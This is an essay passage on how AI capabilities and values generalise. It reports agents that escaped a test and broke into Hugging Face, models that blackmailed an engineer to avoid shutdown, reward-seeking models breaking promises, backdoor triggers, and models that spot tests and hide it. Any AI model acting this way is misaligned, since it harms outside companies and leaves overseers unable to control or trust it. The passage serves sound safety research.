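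The following experiments, in a sealed copy of the July environment with imitation companies as targets, could provide better evidence:

- Test versions of the model saved before and after training rewarded cheating and improvised messages. If only the later versions attack, and they are no better at hacking, a trained habit is the likelier cause.
- Train a copy with the same programming and security practice, but without rewarding cheating or unauthorised messages. If it still builds a board and attacks, it did not need practice at either.
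- Tell the agents truthfully that nobody will score them. If they attack anyway, they are not doing it only for a score.
- Replace the package service and message board with something unlike anything in training. Success would be stronger evidence of far transfer.

GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models used in July, accounted for only about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. That share is weak evidence about its tendency to join unless we also know how many agents of each model OpenAI started.

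OpenAI later tested the models on ExploitGym with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, and found that their tendency to compromise computer systems could fall more than a hundredfold. The models' weights had not changed, so their underlying skills were the same, but whether they used those skills for an attack depended heavily on the conditions.

### A human tester in the same position

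The investigators didn't give people the same test, so any comparison with human security testers is an inference. A professional tester would also combine familiar skills in new ways. A tester new to Hugging Face's systems could still look for the kinds of weakness they had found elsewhere.

A tester normally has a written agreement listing the systems they may attack. If the assigned task was impossible, most would probably tell the client rather than break into another company to learn how the client planned to mark their work. They would know that breaking in could be a crime and could end their career, and that permission from an anonymous colleague on a message board was worthless.

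The agents' reasoning shows that many of them knew the relevant rule too. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then treated a "GO" message from another agent as authorisation. Good human testers may therefore differ from these agents less in recognising unauthorised actions than in refraining from them.

But people also give in to group pressure, and a human tester can call the client, whereas the agents had no obvious way to reach a person. A fair experiment would give teams of human testers an impossible task, pay them by score, and let them find a shared message board and an apparent way into another company. Researchers could then count how many attacked, refused or reported the problem.

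### Was the attack foreseeable?

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world, and says it shows that capable agents can now get around technical controls and take dangerous actions that nobody directed. Its technical report describes "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their goals.

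California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety, and alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

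OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the lawsuit seems to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The spokesperson also pointed to OpenAI's published reports and strengthened safeguards. But OpenAI could have prepared for a problem that every lab has identified, so the first point does little to show that the attack was unforeseeable.

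OpenAI's own timeline supports part of California's case. In late May, a team saw agents using a message board and the internet without permission. On 27 June, staff responding to a security alert linked it to an ExploitGym run that was using the package service in this way, and advised that the run could continue. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded faster to some early signals. The complaint's opening summary doesn't date the 80 incidents, so it is unclear from the summary how many happened before the attack and could have warned OpenAI about it.

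Even so, the attack surprised one of the outside investigators, whose post is titled *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. A developer can foresee that agents will escape a test and misuse what they find without foreseeing that 700 of them will attack a particular company to study a scoring check that doesn't exist. Foreseeing the general danger is enough to give the developer a reason to strengthen isolation and monitoring.

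Whether the break-in could have been foreseen is therefore weak evidence of how far the agents generalised. A teacher may confidently expect a gifted pupil to solve a problem that nobody has taught them, and the solution is still the pupil's own. Surprise is also weak evidence that the agents generalised far, since people may be surprised only because they did not know what the agents had been doing in training. The records from May and June are better evidence of both foreseeability and generalisation. They show that OpenAI had specific warnings and that much of what the agents did in July extended what they had already done.

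## How trained values carry over to new situations

The agents that broke into Hugging Face kept their skills in conditions OpenAI had not planned for, but did not stay within the limits OpenAI wanted. Capability generalisation means that what a system can do carries over to new situations, and value generalisation means that what it aims at or refuses to do carries over. Either can happen without the other. A system that loses its skills in an unfamiliar setting usually just fails, whereas one that keeps its skills and pursues the wrong aim can do a lot of damage. "Values" here means only the aims that best predict a system's behaviour, so even a very simple program can have them.

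### The coin that moved

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated the split in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a video game in which a character must get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. They trained a program by reinforcement learning, rewarding it only for reaching the coin. The training levels varied a great deal, so the program had to become good at jumping and dodging, but the coin was always at the far right.

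The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The program still got through the levels competently, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the right-hand end. Its training had never distinguished between two goals:

- on the training levels, the best play for "get the coin" = the best play for "go right";
- on the new levels, the best play for "get the coin" ≠ the best play for "go right".

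Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The program earns little reward in the new setting because it competently pursues a goal its designers did not intend.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels and 50,000 test levels. Their program got the moved coin 59.1 per cent of the time, compared with 55.5 per cent for a program that only moved and jumped to the right. The researchers attribute the small difference to better dodging. In one level, the trained program jumped against the right-hand wall forever with the coin in plain view behind it. Langosco and colleagues found that their program missed the coin somewhat less often than one that could not see it, so it may also have learned a weak tendency to move towards coins.

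More varied training largely fixed the problem. Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels helped greatly, and *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that varying its position within the rightmost fifth of the level was enough. But the researchers knew which two goals the program had confused, so they knew what to vary. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, a program that had learned to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and usually chose the gem. Training hadn't settled whether colour or shape mattered, so it's hard to call that choice a mistake.

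Most people would go for the coin because they know from other games that coins are worth having. A fairer comparison would replace the coin with a plain block, as Dubey and colleagues did with the objects in their game, and reward people without telling them why. Some people might then also learn to go right.

### The sharp left turn

Nate Soares, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, argued in 2022 that a similar split could be catastrophic in a far more capable system. He expected that some AI would eventually start to generalise well enough to master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, and that at the same moment the good behaviour its developers had trained into it would turn out to be shallow. He called this the "sharp left turn".

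The argument depends on capabilities generalising further than values. One reason to expect this is that false beliefs lead to visible failures. A badly designed bridge falls down, and wrong predictions fail in every field, so a learner is under constant pressure to find methods that work generally. Values don't get corrected in this way. The CoinRun program made no false prediction when it ran past the coin, and it received no signal on the new levels that anything was wrong.

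Soares's main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, but people came to want things like food, sex and friendship, which had usually led to descendants. When human abilities later grew rapidly, people used them to invent contraception. Their skills generalised well enough for them to land on the Moon, but they never acquired the aim of leaving as many descendants as possible.

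The AI researcher Quintin Pope replied in 2023 that evolution provides no evidence for a sharp left turn in AI. Evolution could shape brains only through genes, and most of what a person learned in life died with them. Once people could pass on their knowledge through culture, they progressed far faster than their genes could change. Pope thinks this explains the human leap and that AI will not make a similar one, because training changes a model's weights directly and models already learn from human culture.

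Pope also disputes that the use of contraception or the taste for ice cream shows values failing in a new situation. People today grew up with ice cream and learned to like it, which resembles training a new model on new data. Moving an ancient hunter to a city would be closer to giving an old model a new task.

Critics answered that AI systems could still make something like the human leap if they ran their own experiments and shared the results, because they might then learn much faster than their developers could check. Pope accepts that progress could accelerate if AI does AI research or collects its own training data, but he sees no reason this alone would break a system's values.

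One possible reason is that language models get both their skills and their idea of decent behaviour largely from human writing, so the two tend to improve together. A system that learned mainly by succeeding at tasks could gain the skills without learning to behave decently. Pope's objection is therefore stronger for the models of 2023 than for later ones, which developers train with much more reinforcement learning.

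The evolutionary analogy also depends on what counts as the original goal. Human values generalised badly if that goal was leaving descendants, but rather well if it was what ancient people wanted, since people still share food, make friends and tell stories. However, people have also built factory farms and nuclear weapons, which no ancient way of life had prepared them to judge.

Scores on unfamiliar games rose from under 1 per cent to almost 100 per cent in 2026, which supports Soares's premise that capabilities can generalise a long way. The rise doesn't support a sudden leap within one system, because the scores came from a series of models over six months.

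According to the argument, failure comes only after a leap, so good behaviour in today's models is weak evidence against it. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, the Anthropic researcher evhub (2025) considers most current models "pretty well aligned" but is still very worried about future ones. The remaining premise, that values don't carry over as far as skills, is easier to test on a small scale.

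### Insecure code

In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues published an experiment in which values carried over much further than intended. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies it with an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave people, while the original GPT-4o never did. On a wider set of questions that the researchers had chosen in advance, the fine-tuned model gave such answers about 6 per cent of the time.

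They called this emergent misalignment. Misalignment means aims or behaviour that the developers did not want, and it was "emergent" because the training examples contained only bad code.

In a control experiment, the user in the examples said they needed insecure code for a computer security class, and training on the same code produced almost no hostile answers. The model therefore seems to have learned less from the code itself than from what providing it implied about the assistant. An assistant that secretly gives people unsafe code is malicious, and the model had already learned how malicious characters talk from the many examples in its training text.

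Here a narrow lesson about values spread to almost every subject, which counts against any simple claim that skills spread while values stay close to the training examples. The values that spread were bad, but the result also gives some hope that good values could spread in the same way.

The researchers also trained a version to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a particular trigger. That version gave hostile answers only when the trigger was present, so a tester who didn't know the trigger would have concluded that the model was fine.

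### Pleasing the grader

Reinforcement learning creates an ambiguity much like the one in CoinRun. A grader, usually automatic, scores the model's work during training. If the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that aims for a high score behaves exactly like one that aims to do what the developers want. The two behave differently only when the grader's scores don't match what the developers want.

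Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, deliberately created such differences. They took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that taught skills but included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them on invented articles and textbooks. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. They used training instead of a prompt because a model might disbelieve a claim in a prompt or recognise it as a test.

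The models promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then faced a task they could complete only with that tool. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports how often they broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
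| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was about equally skilled in both conditions, but whether it kept its promise depended heavily on what it thought the grader wanted. Before the extra training, it had already broken the promise at a rate close to 87 per cent.

The method also worked on morally neutral matters. Late versions followed the coding style the grader supposedly preferred more than early ones did, even when users or developers wanted something else. Their preferences between other authorities changed comparatively little. As a check, Højmark and colleagues tested a model that other researchers had trained to cheat on its tasks. Its gap on one coding habit was 86 points, versus 33 for the same model without that training.

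The o3 that the public used had safety training, so these results don't describe it, and the trend was stronger on some tasks than on others. But the results show that an unintended aim can develop during ordinary training for skill and then affect behaviour on tasks as different as formatting code and keeping a promise. A developer who saw only the 9 per cent figure would think the late version was the more honest of the two.

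### Advice about other people's dilemmas

In 2025, Anthropic researchers put AI models in fictional situations where misbehaving would help them, and some models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried various ways of training such misbehaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour on three tests, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

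| Further training | Amount (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Near-copies of the tests, in which the AI resists temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More near-copies with reasons | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Surprisingly, the model in the second row still misbehaved two-thirds as often as before, even after training on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in almost the same situation as the test. Adding reasons to the examples helped much more than the examples alone. Training on advice worked as well as the largest set of near-copies of the test, using a twenty-eighth of the text, even though the AI only discusses a user's dilemma in the advice and has to act in the tests.

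Training on near-copies of the tests that included reasons nearly eliminated misbehaviour on those tests, but the model trained on advice did best overall in a separate automated audit covering many kinds of misbehaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that was trained on near-copies, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. In very different situations, however, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. Training on near-copies can therefore leave much of the misbehaviour in place while making the test useless for detecting it.

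The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. In the last step of preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent, barely lower than with no training. In a related experiment, Li, Wichers and colleagues' *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026) found that two models could learn different values from identical examples if they had first been trained on different written accounts of how they should behave. As with the insecure code, what a model learned from an example depended on the explanation that came with it.

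The advice may instead have worked because practice with ethical dilemmas made the model quicker to suspect that a dramatic dilemma was a test. Sonnet 4 could not have read about these tests in pretraining, which ended before Anthropic published them, but it could still have found them suspicious. Kutasov and colleagues also used the tests to compare many sets of training data, so the separate audit is better evidence than the score of 1 per cent.

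Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, is less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the May results. Most of what Kutasov and colleagues tried first generalised poorly, even to near-copies, and they found their best method only after a lot of trial and error. They tested it mainly on older and smaller models, whereas Lindsey was explaining the team's priorities at the end of 2026.

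Finding such methods may become easier. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents search for ways to reduce ten known failures, such as deception and flattery. The agents' best methods also worked on larger models and on a test the agents had not used. But researchers already knew how to measure all ten failures, and a new situation may produce one that nobody has thought to look for.

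### Do people notice what models miss?

One explanation for these failures, proposed in August 2026, is that models lack an ability people have. When people meet an unfamiliar moral situation, they first notice that it doesn't fit their usual concepts, then work out which features matter, and then weigh them. Language models are good at the weighing because they have been trained on so much moral philosophy, but on this view they accept whatever description of the situation they are given. A cunning description can make slavery sound kind, and a model that never questions it will carefully weigh the wrong features.

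The argument's main example is a riddle based on a story about Plato, who is said to have defined man as a featherless biped, and Diogenes, who is said to have responded by producing a plucked chicken. In the riddle, a listener grabs "one of his fellows" by the neck and says that the fellow can't be human because he is small, pale and a bit stupid. Claude Fable 5 concluded that the fellow was human. It mentioned the chicken from the Plato story but did not mention that the fellow might be a chicken too.

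One misleading riddle is very weak evidence, especially since nobody reported giving it to people. Many would surely also assume that a "fellow" was human.

People also often miss things that don't fit. In 2013 Trafton Drew and colleagues asked 24 radiologists to look for signs of cancer in lung scans, one of which contained a picture of a gorilla. Twenty did not notice it. In Gick and Holyoak's experiment, most students overlooked a helpful story they had just read. What people notice seems to depend heavily on what they are looking for, even when they are experts working in their own field.

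The evidence on models is mixed. In support of the argument, some models of early 2026 mistook new games for Tetris or Frogger, and some models in AutumnBench kept applying a rule after recognising that the test contradicted it. But many of the agents in the July attack recognised that Hugging Face was off limits and attacked it anyway, so being better at noticing would not have been enough.

Noticing that a situation differs from training does help when a system responds by asking a person about its goal. Armstrong and colleagues built a CoinRun program that compared 50 of the new levels with its training and produced two guesses about its goal. It could then show a person a picture of each and ask which was right. With that one answer and some further practice, it got the coin 71.7 per cent of the time, compared with 65.4 per cent when it pursued both goals without asking and 59.1 per cent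 for the ordinary program. However, the company that ran the test owns the method, and the program could explore before anything depended on its choice, which a real emergency would not allow.

### When a model suspects a test

Models are very good at noticing signs that they are being tested. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 per cent of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of its values.

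The model may have considered the possibility without believing it, and the figure doesn't show that considering it changed the model's behaviour. But the figure leaves very few cases that show what the model does when the possibility doesn't occur to it. Suppose a model would misbehave in one of every 100 such cases. Only about 40 of 1,000 test cases would be of that kind, and there would be a two-in-three chance of seeing no misbehaviour in any of them.

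Even those 40 might not be free of suspicion. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) translated the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.6 into words and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*).

Models that suspect they are being tested are a particular problem for testing value generalisation, because the tester has to invent a situation unlike anything in training, and its strangeness may reveal that it is a test. A reward-seeking model would then behave as well as it could. When Højmark and colleagues described a conflict between users and graders in a prompt, one model sided with the users because it expected graders to reward that. A model may also mistake a real situation for a test and do something it would otherwise consider too dangerous.

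Psychologists have the same difficulty with people, who usually know when they are in an experiment. In 1973 John Darley and Daniel Batson avoided this by sending 40 theology students to another building, past a man slumped and groaning in a doorway. Help was offered by 63 per cent of the students who had time to spare and 10 per cent of those in a great hurry. Some students were on their way to give a talk on the parable of the Good Samaritan, but this made no significant difference to whether they helped. Their training in ethics carried over rather unreliably, which the researchers could observe only because the students believed the man was a real stranger.

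The nearest equivalent for a model is to study records of its real work, but these rarely include the unusual situations that matter most. Testers can also imitate such situations using real files and conversations, though the imitations have to become more convincing as models get better at spotting them.
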